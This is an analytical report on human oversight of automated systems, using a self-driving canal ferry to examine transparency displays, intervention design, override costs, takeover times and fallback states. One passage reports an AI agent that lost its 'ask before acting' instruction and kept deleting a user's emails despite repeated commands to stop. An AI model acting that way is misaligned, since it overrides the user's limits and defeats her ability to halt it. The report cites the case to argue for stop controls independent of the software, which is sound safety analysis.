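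When more money depended on a decision, participants checked the advice more and rejected more of the wrong advice, although they also reported a higher workload. Motivation helped them catch errors where extra information had not, which supports Sterz and colleagues' decision to treat an overseer's intentions separately from her knowledge.

Wright's participants may have caught more errors because checking was easier for them. They could compare one stated reason with one message from the commander, while the students had to compare several bars and symbols with a map. Nobody has tested this by varying only the effort of checking within one of these tasks, but it suggests that a ferry's display should put each claim next to its evidence.

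### Showing how confident the system is

A system could also show its operator when to be careful. In the experiment with 131 students, about half saw a label beside each recommendation marking the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew from their training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Overall, these students did no better than those who saw no labels.

They did use the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its advice, both good and bad. Their bias towards accepting or rejecting advice changed from mission to mission, but their ability to tell good advice from bad stayed about the same. Adding the charts made no difference to this. The low-confidence label seems mainly to have made people reject advice more often, rather than examine the evidence more closely as intended.

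*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information reduced pilots' automation bias in decisions about icing. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some said they did. The same strategy would fail if the advice were right 60% of the time. Unless low-confidence advice is usually wrong, people also need a good way to check it.

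Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence percentages instead of labels. Fifty-six students used an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from another, and half of them saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The percentages made no significant difference to how often students followed the aid's advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted it. When the aid was wrong, students who saw its confidence accepted its advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is not evidence that confidence percentages help people catch errors.

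The confidence figures were poorly calibrated. The aid was always right on the easiest problems, yet it displayed a confidence of 75–80%. On the hardest, it was right only 59% of the time and displayed 65–69%. Displayed confidence fell by only about ten percentage points while accuracy fell by 41. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against badly calibrated confidence displays than against confidence displays in general.

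### Explaining the system beforehand

Pharmer and colleagues had more success with explanations given before the task. At sea, the usual rule in such an encounter is to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier experiment, students had often ignored the aid's advice to turn left. For the new experiment, the team added the collision rules to the aid's algorithm and told 72 students that its advice took those rules into account. The students could then infer that there was a reason for any advice to break the usual rule.

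The students accepted wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier experiment. Pharmer and colleagues also report that students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, up from 48%. But elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier figure for left turns as 63%, which would mean there was no improvement.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the team changed both the algorithm and the instructions, so students may have responded to better advice, to the explanation, or to both. A cleaner test would use the same algorithm for everyone and explain it to only half. This would be worth running because a briefing before a shift is easy to give and takes none of the operator's attention during a crossing.

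### Letting operators choose what they see

In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, letting participants choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate. Those who had the choice picked the fuller display on 41% of missions. They picked it more often when missions seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were higher.

If a system gives more detail only when an operator asks for it, she may miss errors that occur when the task seems easy. She may ask when the canal is full of boats, but she has no reason to ask when the software has missed a kayak and the display shows nothing unusual.

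Leaving the fuller display on all the time did not improve accuracy in this study either, although people decided faster. When the team combined the results of its experiments on this task, the fuller display improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload. For tasks like these, the evidence slightly favours leaving it on.

### A test with ship navigators

The experiment closest to the ferry case is by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four versions, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

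The more transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but transparency cancelled that effect. However, when the display also showed the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans.

For the ferry, these results deserve more weight than those of the student experiments, because the participants were professionals working on a problem from their own field. The displays also drew on their colleagues' knowledge. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that collects this research, describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five.

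The navigators in the experiment only had to interpret what they saw. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes future operators who would also have to take over when necessary. The experiment tested how well the navigators understood the system, but not whether they would take over at the right moment or steer well afterward.

Van de Merwe and colleagues caution developers about using such displays when time is short. If the operator spent an extra five seconds reading the reasons for the ferry's actions, the ferry would travel about eight metres further at 3 knots. In an emergency, the display should therefore show her the kayak and the ferry's next move first, and the reasons only when she has time to read them.

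## What must be in place before a person can intervene?

Most experiments on transparency give people working controls and vary only what they can see. On a real ferry, for example, someone also has to design the controls and decide who may use them. If the operator can only stop the ferry or leave it alone, she can't respond well to most problems, which call for something in between, such as slowing down for a minute.

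In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that designers should plan these responses as a set. He defines an intervention as an exceptional, temporary change in which a person steps in and the automation resumes after a certain time or event.

### From a pause to a new threshold

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels. He applies the levels to processes a machine controls continuously, such as parking a car, and to separate decisions, such as whether to replace a pump.

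| Level | Continuous process | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause or reject | Stop the car while some small children pass, then let it go on parking. | Ignore a warning that a pump will fail, and wait. |
| 2. Take over the details | Park by hand to keep the car off the soil around a tree. | Change the quantity in one order that a warehouse system has prepared. |
| 3. Change data, a threshold or a rule this once | Make the car change direction further from the tree. | Raise the pressure fluctuation that the system tolerates in this pump. |
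| 4. Change it to see what happens | Raise a heating system's alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed. | Check whether earlier, correct pump warnings would still appear with the higher threshold. |
| 5. Change it for a future period or future cases | Water the garden less for the next few days. | Delay one type of order until a supplier updates its warranties. |
| 6. Change several connected processes or cases | Delay several household appliances until the sun is back. | Hold an order until a court rules on a precedent, although other deliveries depend on it. |

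Higher levels require more planning. A driver who pauses the car only has to decide when to let it continue, while a plant operator who raises the pump's threshold has to anticipate what the system will then fail to report. She can reduce the risk by keeping a spare pump ready, and if the old pump keeps running, she learns something about how reliable the warnings are.

Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, without observing anyone intervene. The order seems doubtful for the ferry. Manual control ranks low because people can often do it by routine, like a driver who parks every day. But an operator who hasn't docked a boat for a year may find it easier to type in a larger safety distance than to steer.

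*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes three kinds of control for people who supervise ships from shore. In direct control, the operator works the ship's functions herself, for example by steering a ferry with a joystick. In tactical control, she influences the decisions of one ship's automation, for example by telling it to keep 30 metres from a kayak. In strategic control, she instructs the whole fleet, for example to go slowly during a regatta. A control room with only a joystick and a stop button doesn't provide tactical or strategic control.

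She also needs to know which part of the system to correct. In the parking example, the driver could stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, tell the software to turn earlier, or press a button for each change of direction. Herrmann argues that she should know whether the problem came from a dirty camera or from the system's inability to account for the soil around a tree. Transparency can help her choose between these interventions, but only if the designer has provided them.

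### Emergency stops and permanent changes

Herrmann uses automatic brakes in trucks to distinguish intervention from an emergency stop. When a car joins the motorway just in front of a truck, the brakes may come on unnecessarily. Some drivers therefore switch the system off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which the system switches itself back on and signals that it has done so.

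An emergency stop may also require a slow and costly restart, so people avoid using it and instead let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial workaround. A ferry operator who sees an unclear shape in the water would probably stop more readily if she could press "hold position" and later "continue" than if she had to restart the engines after each stop.

Automatic resumption can also be dangerous, because the kayak may still be there when the ferry starts moving again after 30 seconds. It would be safer for the ferry to wait until the operator confirms that the water is clear, which Herrmann's first level allows. He also suggests that a system might end an intervention by itself if the intervention could lead to danger. On the ferry, software that has missed a kayak could then cancel the operator's attempt to avoid it.

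Herrmann distinguishes intervention from permanent changes, which he calls reconfiguration. He illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine. Turning a knob to get more water in one cup is an intervention if the next person still gets the usual coffee, and a reconfiguration if it changes every later cup. Likewise, an operator who widens the ferry's safety distance for a regatta could mislead the next shift if the setting stays in force.

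When people keep making the same intervention, the system probably needs a permanent change. If a driver suspends the brakes at every motorway entrance, for example, the designers could make that step unnecessary. Herrmann therefore wants systems to record interventions and employees to note their reasons. Gaube and colleagues use "intervention" more broadly, to include retraining and redesign. Herrmann's narrower meaning is useful at a shared control desk, where everyone needs to know which changes will expire.

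Herrmann found single features of the kind of interface he describes, such as the "party" button on a heating system, but no complete example. His argument for giving people several ways to intervene is sensible, but nobody has tested whether doing so makes oversight safer.

### Is the overseer able to act?

Gaube and colleagues give two preconditions for successful intervention: the overseer must be capable of acting, and the intervention must be feasible in the situation. Her capability includes an accurate understanding of what is happening, which a display can support. It also has four other parts, each of which can fail while the screen shows everything correctly:

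- *Authority.* The operator sees that the ferry is not slowing for a kayak, but her login only lets her watch. The supervisor who can authorise a stop is on the phone.
- *Skill.* She takes the joystick and turns away from the kayak, but misjudges the wind and hits a moored boat.
- *Willingness.* She could stop the ferry but expects trouble from her manager if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.
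- *Coordination.* Two operators are watching the same ferry, and each assumes that the other is dealing with it.

Willingness is the hardest of the four to check, because an operator who is reluctant to intervene looks the same as one who has no reason to. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that people may treat an algorithm's recommendation as a default and be reluctant to depart from it. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high risk score, for example, and a doctor may fear the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure.

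Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found evidence of this in bail decisions. She compared cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If so, the algorithm affects decisions even when it gives judges no new information.

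An operator who lets the ferry continue can likewise blame the software for a collision, but if she stops it unnecessarily, the delay is her fault. Better information would not remove this difference. Herrmann notes that many employees will reject a system's output only if their organisation protects or encourages them when they do. The ferry company could promise in writing not to penalise anyone for stopping the ferry in good faith, but its managers would have to keep that promise even on busy days.

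### Is the intervention feasible?

A capable operator may still have no intervention worth making. The factors that Gaube and colleagues list include effort, cost, urgency and risk, and all four can cause trouble on a ferry with a perfect display:

- *Effort.* The command to slow down sits three menus deep, and she has to enter it separately for each ferry.
- *Cost.* Every manual stop takes the ferry out of service for an inspection, so one stop cancels the afternoon's crossings.
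- *Urgency.* The kayak is ten metres ahead. At 3 knots the ferry covers that distance in about six and a half seconds, but it needs eight seconds to respond and stop.
- *Risk.* Stopping would leave the ferry in the path of a larger boat close behind.

Frequency matters as well. An operator can easily correct one crossing a day, but not one every two minutes on each of four ferries.

These failures need different remedies. Training will not shorten the ferry's stopping distance, and someone who lacks permission to use a connection gains nothing from a faster one. Some problems affect both preconditions. For example, if managers punish delays, stopping has worse consequences and operators become less willing to do it.

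### Options that exist only in name

A company may list a stop button among its safeguards even though pressing it does nothing. Sterz and colleagues count such a button as a pseudo-option, and they say the same of cases where a workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. They add that time pressure can take away a real option, for instance when people have only a split second to override an output.

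In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw kept working after Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told it to stop. She had connected it to her email and told it to ask before acting. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost this instruction when it compressed its record of their conversation. It then tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, she described watching the deletions on her phone, unable to stop them, and running to the computer that hosted the agent.

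Yue could see what the agent was doing, and she had the skill, the authority and good reason to stop it. Her commands failed because they worked only if the agent followed them. A reliable stop control has to work even when the software does not follow instructions, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox or, on a ferry, to the motors.

Other options work, but the consequences for the person who uses them are too severe. In an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how NaviHealth, owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in a nursing home. NaviHealth's case managers could recommend a longer stay, and a physician then made the final decision.

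In 2022, NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across each manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined and possibly dismissed for missing the target. UnitedHealth denied using the tool to refuse care and said that it assessed employees on many factors.

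If the physicians considered each recommendation for a longer stay on its merits, making one was a real but unattractive option, and the target mainly made the case managers less willing to use it. However, the case managers also said that physicians refused most of their requests. If the physicians refused by default, recommending a longer stay was closer to a pseudo-option.

A company can find a broken stop button by pressing it, but to find an override that staff are afraid to use, it has to check how often they override the system, what happens to their requests, and what happens to the staff afterwards.

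### When only one choice is left

In the drone experiment described earlier, Faas and colleagues gave 274 overseers a simulated AI aid that left each of them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. A sound announced each emergency, such as strong wind or a broken propeller, and the choices appeared ten seconds later. In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and the aid never removed that action. No action would save the drone in the tenth emergency.

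People with a single option felt the least responsible for that last crash, although they had made the best decisions until then. The published test statistics imply that differences between groups account for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked ratings of their own responsibility. The figure is about 21% for their sense of having caused the crash or been able to prevent it, and 7% for their sense of having been able to foresee and understand it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups.

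Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had already reported, in *Give Me a Choice*, how meaningful the same participants found the work. On a seven-point scale, people with one option rated it about 5.0 after the first emergency and 4.7 after the ninth. People with six options rated it about 5.3 and 5.4. These differences are small, but they appeared within a session of about 40 minutes. An operator who only confirms the software's choice for months might lose interest in the work and become less attentive.

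Among people with at least two options, the share of correct decisions was about five percentage points higher for each additional point of perceived autonomy. This does not prove that autonomy improves decisions, because participants learned after each emergency whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more in control.

Participants who were given only one option could still reject it, but doing so never saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, and warn designers against adding pseudo-choices to create that feeling.

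The tenth emergency supports their warning better than their conclusion. All six actions led to a crash, so nobody had a meaningful choice, yet people who could choose between two or more actions felt more responsible than those with only one. Apparently the appearance of a choice was enough to make people feel more responsible. Previous crashes may also have influenced the ratings, because people with several options had probably lost drones through their own mistakes. In either case, a company cannot show that its operators have real control by asking whether they feel responsible.

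Faas and colleagues also ask whether the law should require human oversight when performance improves only if the overseer has no meaningful choice. If the software were always right, there would be little safety reason to require oversight. But if a ferry's software sometimes misses kayaks, the operator needs to be able to choose actions the software has greyed out. The designer can still remove actions that are dangerous in every situation. The experiment suggests that people with two options feel no less responsible than people with six.

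### The cost of mistaken overrides

When people can intervene easily, they can also more easily override software that is right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who could overrule an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been had they followed the algorithm and released the same share of people.

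About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better. In a survey, these judges put more weight on facts the algorithm did not consider, such as drug use, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

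People may also override good advice out of concern for how they look to others. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. The treatment group followed them less often, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. By the paper's rough calculation, the answers this group gave in place of the AI's were right about 25% of the time.

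These results are a serious objection to judging oversight by how freely people can intervene. Gaube and colleagues instead propose judging it by the net reduction of harm, which would mean weighing mistaken overrides against the errors that people prevent.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of people who receive advice from an AI system. Rearranged to show the overrides separately, it is:

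final accuracy = *p*AI + *p*H(1 − *p*AI)(1 − FAR) − (1 − *p*H)*p*AI(1 − HR)

Here *p*AI is the software's accuracy and *p*H is the accuracy of the person's judgement. FAR is how often the person accepts wrong advice when her own view was right, and HR is how often she accepts right advice when her own view was wrong. The second term therefore gives the correct overrides, and the last gives the wrong ones.

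Suppose the ferry's software makes 10,000 decisions about whether to slow down, and 95% are correct. The operator's own judgement is right 90% of the time. She overrides the software in nine out of ten cases where she is right and it is wrong, and in two out of ten where she is wrong and it is right. The engineers then raise the software's accuracy to 99%, while her accuracy and override rates stay the same.

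| Per 10,000 decisions | Software 95% accurate | Software 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 500 | 100 |
| Right overrides | 405 | 81 |
| Wrong overrides | 190 | 198 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 285 | 217 |

With the older software, the operator reduces the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 285. With the better software, she increases it from 100 to 217. Her judgement and habits have not changed, but the better software leaves far fewer errors for her to correct and about as many correct decisions that she could wrongly override.

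The comparison changes again if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose the better software's 100 errors are all failures to slow for a kayak, each causing 100 units of harm, and the operator's wrong overrides are all needless stops, each causing 1 unit. Without her, the total harm is 10,000 units. With her, it is 2,098, because she leaves 19 of the software's errors uncorrected and adds 198 needless stops. She reduces the harm by almost four-fifths even though she more than doubles the number of wrong decisions.

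If each wrong override means steering by hand towards moored boats and has a harm of 50, the total harm with her is 11,800. Passengers and kayakers would then be safer if she left the software alone. In this example, her interventions reduce overall harm as long as a mistaken override does less than about 41% of the harm of a missed kayak.

The formula assumes that the person and the software make mistakes independently. On a canal they often won't, because low sun can hide a kayak from both the software and an operator who relies on the same cameras. The operator would then make fewer correct overrides than the table shows.

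The ferry company should therefore make an intervention easy to use if a mistaken one does little harm. The operator should be able to hold the ferry's position with a single press whenever she is in doubt, provided stopping there is safe. Manual steering needs more safeguards, such as regular practice and a warning about nearby obstacles. The company should also review a sample of interventions, and of crossings where nobody intervened, to estimate how many overrides were right or wrong and how many errors nobody corrected. Penalising every needless stop might prevent many of the 198 wrong overrides, but operators would probably make fewer of the 81 right ones too.

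## How does a person recover control and restore a safe state?

When an automated ferry heads for something its software has not identified, the operator on shore has to notice the alarm, understand what is wrong, choose a response and work the controls. The ferry then needs time to respond. She prevents a collision only if

noticing + understanding + choosing + acting + the ferry's response < time to harm

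Time to harm runs from the first sign of trouble to the collision that would happen if nobody did anything.

Suppose the alarm described earlier sounds 45 seconds before a collision, while she is busy with another ferry. The table compares its clear message with a vague "obstacle warning". All the times are invented.

| Step | Vague alarm | Clear alarm |
|---|---|---|
| She notices | 12 s | 3 s |
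| She understands | 22 s | 9 s |
| She chooses | 6 s | 4 s |
| She acts | 4 s | 4 s |
| The ferry responds and stops | 8 s | 8 s |
| Total | 52 s | 28 s |
| Left over from 45 s | −7 s | 17 s |

With the vague alarm, she is seven seconds too late. This slightly overstates the delay, because the ferry covers less distance as it slows. If it brakes steadily, she has about four more seconds, but she is still about three seconds too late.

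Transparency shortens the first three steps. It helps little with the fourth, except by showing her which controls work, and it cannot change how long the ferry takes to stop. Those last two steps take 12 seconds here. If a kayak comes out from behind a moored boat six seconds away, even an operator who understood the situation immediately could not stop the ferry in time. More information can also lengthen the second step, as van de Merwe and colleagues found with ship navigators.

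The company can also increase the time to harm by using sensors that detect objects further away, or software that slows the ferry as soon as it raises the alarm. Halving the ferry's speed would increase the time to harm from 45 seconds to 90.

### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves until the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

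Much of that range reflects how much time people had to take over. In one experiment, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants who saw a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds. Across all the studies, the mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how quickly drivers can respond and partly on how quickly they feel they need to, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates the two.

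They also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives better evidence about causes:

- Drivers who were holding a device, such as a phone, took 1.33 seconds longer.
- Drivers who were looking at something else with their hands free took only 0.29 seconds longer.
- Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were a full second faster the next time.
- Drivers who heard or felt the request were 1.41 seconds faster than those who only saw it, although few studies tested this.

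These findings support the alarm's use of a tone and seat vibration. A ferry company could also act on them by keeping phones out of operators' hands and holding regular drills. The effects may well be larger or smaller in a control room.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take, and they are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), two members of Zhang's team, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages suggest, and described collisions as outliers among takeover times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took an average of 3.32 seconds in moderate traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If their times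 followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses, a car that allowed only the average time would give a large share of them too little. About one in 20 would need more than six seconds, and one in 100 would need about eight.

Nearly all the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used simulators, and only five used a real car. Liang and colleagues contrast its mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. If the figure differs this much between simulated and real cars, it needs testing before anyone applies it to a shore control centre.

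### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. They measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, so the car must still brake or turn within the buffer. A five-second buffer would be too short for the ferry, which needs eight seconds to stop.

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. They cite research suggesting that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is plausible, but they give no figures for it, and a preprint of the same review (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) presented it as a hypothesis that researchers still had to validate and quantify.

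An adaptive alarm on the ferry might give the operator 45 seconds' warning if she was already watching, and 70 if she was dealing with another ferry. It would have to estimate how busy she was and, like an adaptive display, could get this wrong. It also could not give her 70 seconds' warning of a kayak that had only just come into view.

### Touching the controls and driving well

Researchers use different endpoints when they measure how long a driver takes to resume control. Some stop timing when the driver puts her hands back on the wheel or presses a button to start manual driving. Liang and colleagues prefer to stop at the first deliberate input, which studies usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2° or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. They cite evidence that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, perhaps because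 the movement is largely a reflex.

Neither point shows that the driver is driving well. She may turn the wheel by 3° within two seconds and still not have seen the motorcycle beside her. Martens and Zhang note that the meta-analysis investigated how quickly people took over, not how well. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time tend to respond quickly but overreact.

A ferry operator can grab the joystick after only four seconds and still steer into a moored boat. A company that tests its operators should record takeover time, but also how close the ferry came to other boats and how long it took to return to a steady course.

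### Where the 27 seconds come from

Saghafian and colleagues claim that drivers need about 27 seconds to recover from another task. They cite *Human-vehicle cooperation in automated driving*, a 2019 paper in which Biondi, Alvarez and Jeong review other people's research. The figure almost certainly comes from an experiment by a University of Utah team, which reported the same number three years before the review. Biondi had been a research scientist at that university.

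*Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes that experiment, in which 257 people drove ordinary cars around a 2.7-mile loop in Salt Lake City. They steered and braked themselves throughout. At set points on the route, they used voice commands to make a phone call or tune the radio. A small red light flashed at the edge of their vision every three to five seconds, and they pressed a switch on their thumb as soon as they saw it.

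Drivers still reacted slowly to the light after they had finished with the voice system. Strayer and colleagues sorted the reaction times into three-second intervals and compared each with undistracted driving. The difference remained statistically significant for up to 27 seconds.

The experiment therefore measured how long a voice command continues to slow the reactions of someone already driving. It involved no automation or takeover, and the drivers were not incapacitated for 27 seconds. On the curve that Strayer and colleagues fitted to their data, the average reaction took about 0.81 seconds in the first interval, 0.66 seconds in the third and 0.53 seconds in the ninth, so more than half of that improvement came within nine seconds. The 27-second figure also depends on the size of the study, because smaller remaining differences can be detected with a larger sample.

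The lingering distraction itself seems to be real. Scientific American reported on two later experiments led by Strayer, in which people paid less attention to a driving task for at least half a minute after a distraction ended.

An operator who breaks off a phone call to deal with the ferry may well press "hold position" within a few seconds, but for the next half minute she may be slower to notice a second kayak. Adding 27 seconds to the total takeover time would overstate the delay before she acts, but those seconds still matter when assessing how well she watches the canal afterwards.

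### Ten minutes in a crisis

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, give a much longer time. They observe that in a crisis it can take ten minutes to see what is happening, understand it and act correctly. They did not measure this in an experiment, but inferred it from three comparisons:

- An industrial guideline on alarms specifies that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes.
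- In 2009, the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 lost all engine power after hitting a flock of birds. They had long experience and an excellent cockpit, and took two minutes to decide what to do. Johnsen and Park consider this an exceptional minimum.
- Radar equipment that helps ships avoid collisions takes between one and three minutes to identify a problem.

The comparisons do not establish a figure of ten minutes. The guideline says an operator should receive at most six alarms an hour, which averages one every ten minutes, but it does not specify how long a person needs to handle each one. The radar figure is for a machine. Johnsen and Park recommend assessing the time for each case and give two to ten minutes as the typical range.

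Johnsen and Park's broader point is still convincing. A driver who takes over usually sees an obstacle on the road and has to brake or steer, while someone in a control room may face several alarms at once and have to work out which fault caused the others. The ferry's operator could face either kind of problem. Avoiding a kayak would be like the driver's task, while dealing with smoke in the battery room and a failing thruster at the same time would be like the crises Johnsen and Park have in mind.

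Recovering control is harder from a distance. In 2018, Man and colleagues studied people monitoring ships remotely. According to Saghafian and colleagues' summary, the people on shore found it harder to form an accurate picture of the situation and choose the safest action. Experienced operators did better because their mental models helped them decide which tasks and alarms to deal with first. A remote operator cannot smell smoke or feel the deck tilt, so she may take longer than a captain on board to understand what is happening.

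If the person overseeing an automated ferry needs ten minutes to understand a fault, no realistic collision warning will give her enough time. The ferry therefore needs a safe state it can stay in while she works out what is wrong.

### What makes a state safe

A system is in a safe state when the risk of harm is acceptably low and can be kept low. Safe states differ from system to system.

A car can usually reach a safe state by stopping. SAE International, the engineering association whose levels of driving automation the car industry uses, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that a driver or an automated system brings the car to when the trip cannot or should not continue. At SAE's level 3, the car relies on its driver to take over when prompted, while at level 4 it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without the driver's help.

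A "minimal" risk can still be large. A car with a failed steering motor may only be able to stop in its motorway lane in fog, which is more dangerous than stopping on the hard shoulder. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and what is coming up behind it.

A ferry cannot just switch off its motors, because wind and current would carry it away. To hold its position, it needs working thrusters, a way to measure its position, and power. Suppose its battery can hold it in place for 40 minutes in a light wind but only 10 minutes in a strong one, and the rescue boat takes 20 minutes to arrive. Holding position is then a safe state only in a light wind. In a strong wind, the ferry would need to drop an anchor or continue slowly to the quay.

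An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its crew has to solve the problem, or at least contain it, while keeping the aircraft flying until it can land. The pilots of Flight 1549 had to do this without enough engine power to stay in the air, and glided down to the Hudson River.

### Fallback states for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July 2026, and a mandatory version should enter into force in 2032. The code covers cargo ships and not passenger ferries, but its terms suit a ferry well.

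The code starts from an "operational envelope", a description of what a ship can do and the conditions in which it can do it safely. It then distinguishes several conditions, given here with examples from the ferry:

- In a *degraded state*, something has gone wrong but the ship as a whole is still within its envelope. Low sun has blinded one camera, and the radar and the other cameras are sufficient.
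- In a *fallback state*, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and has entered a condition that its designers defined in advance. The ferry has lost its connection to the shore and is holding position.
- In an *unsafe state*, the ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state. The ferry has lost both its connection and its thrusters, and is drifting.

A fallback response covers entering the fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it, so designers must plan the return to normal service as well as the stop. IMO also wants the response to be testable and the ship to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, with a separate alert if it needs to enter one but cannot. The second alert matters more to the ferry's operator, because she has time to act if the ferry is holding position but not if it is drifting.

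Depending on the risk, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state. Holding position and anchoring are reasonably independent, since an anchor still works when the thrusters fail. The code requires that the ship or its remote operators be able to activate the anchoring arrangements during fallback. If the ship goes beyond its fallback states, the company must use its contingency plans, such as sending a rescue boat.

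The code is less consistent about what a fallback state is. In a passage on tolerating faults, it equates the term with continuing to operate at reduced performance. A ferry heading to the quay at 1 knot and a ferry that has stopped could therefore both be in a fallback state. This flexibility is useful because the safest option varies, but a company has to specify which state it means before anyone can test it.

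### Should the person or the machine get there?

The code relies on both people and the ship's own systems to restore a safe state. A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, and remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The ship itself should enter a fallback state when necessary, including when it loses its connection.

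The code's requirement that operators always be prepared is hard to meet, because Bainbridge's argument about vigilance applies to ship operators too. The code also does not state how long "ample time" is. Its requirement for fallback states is more realistic, because operators have the time they need if the ship can wait safely.

A machine has to reach the safe state by itself in at least two situations. One is when the person's steps take longer than the time to harm, as with the kayak six seconds away. The other is when no trustworthy command can arrive, such as when the connection has failed or someone has broken into the control centre's computers. For a break-in, the code calls for a way to cut off the centre, after which the ship either enters a fallback state or is controlled from another location.

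But the operator must also be able to trigger the fallback, because the ferry's software will not stop for a kayak it has failed to detect. An automatic stop may also be wrong. If the software has not detected a larger boat close behind, it could stop the ferry in that boat's path. Designers should therefore also let the operator override the fallback, provided that she has enough time and a better view.

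Once the ferry is holding its position safely, the urgent part is over and the case for human control is stronger. Somebody has to find out what went wrong, decide whether it is safe to continue and reassure the passengers. These tasks take minutes and call for judgement about things that the software may not represent at all. Either the software or the operator could start the fallback, a simple and separate mechanism would carry it out, and only the operator would end it.

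She also has to know who is in control at any moment. The code requires that only one location can have control at a time, and that both the ship and the control centre clearly show which one has it. Otherwise, if an operator takes over during a fault and then hands the ferry to a more experienced colleague, each might believe the other is steering. When command of a ship passes to another master, the code calls for giving the new master enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility. A safe hold can provide that time, which would hardly exist ten seconds before a collision.

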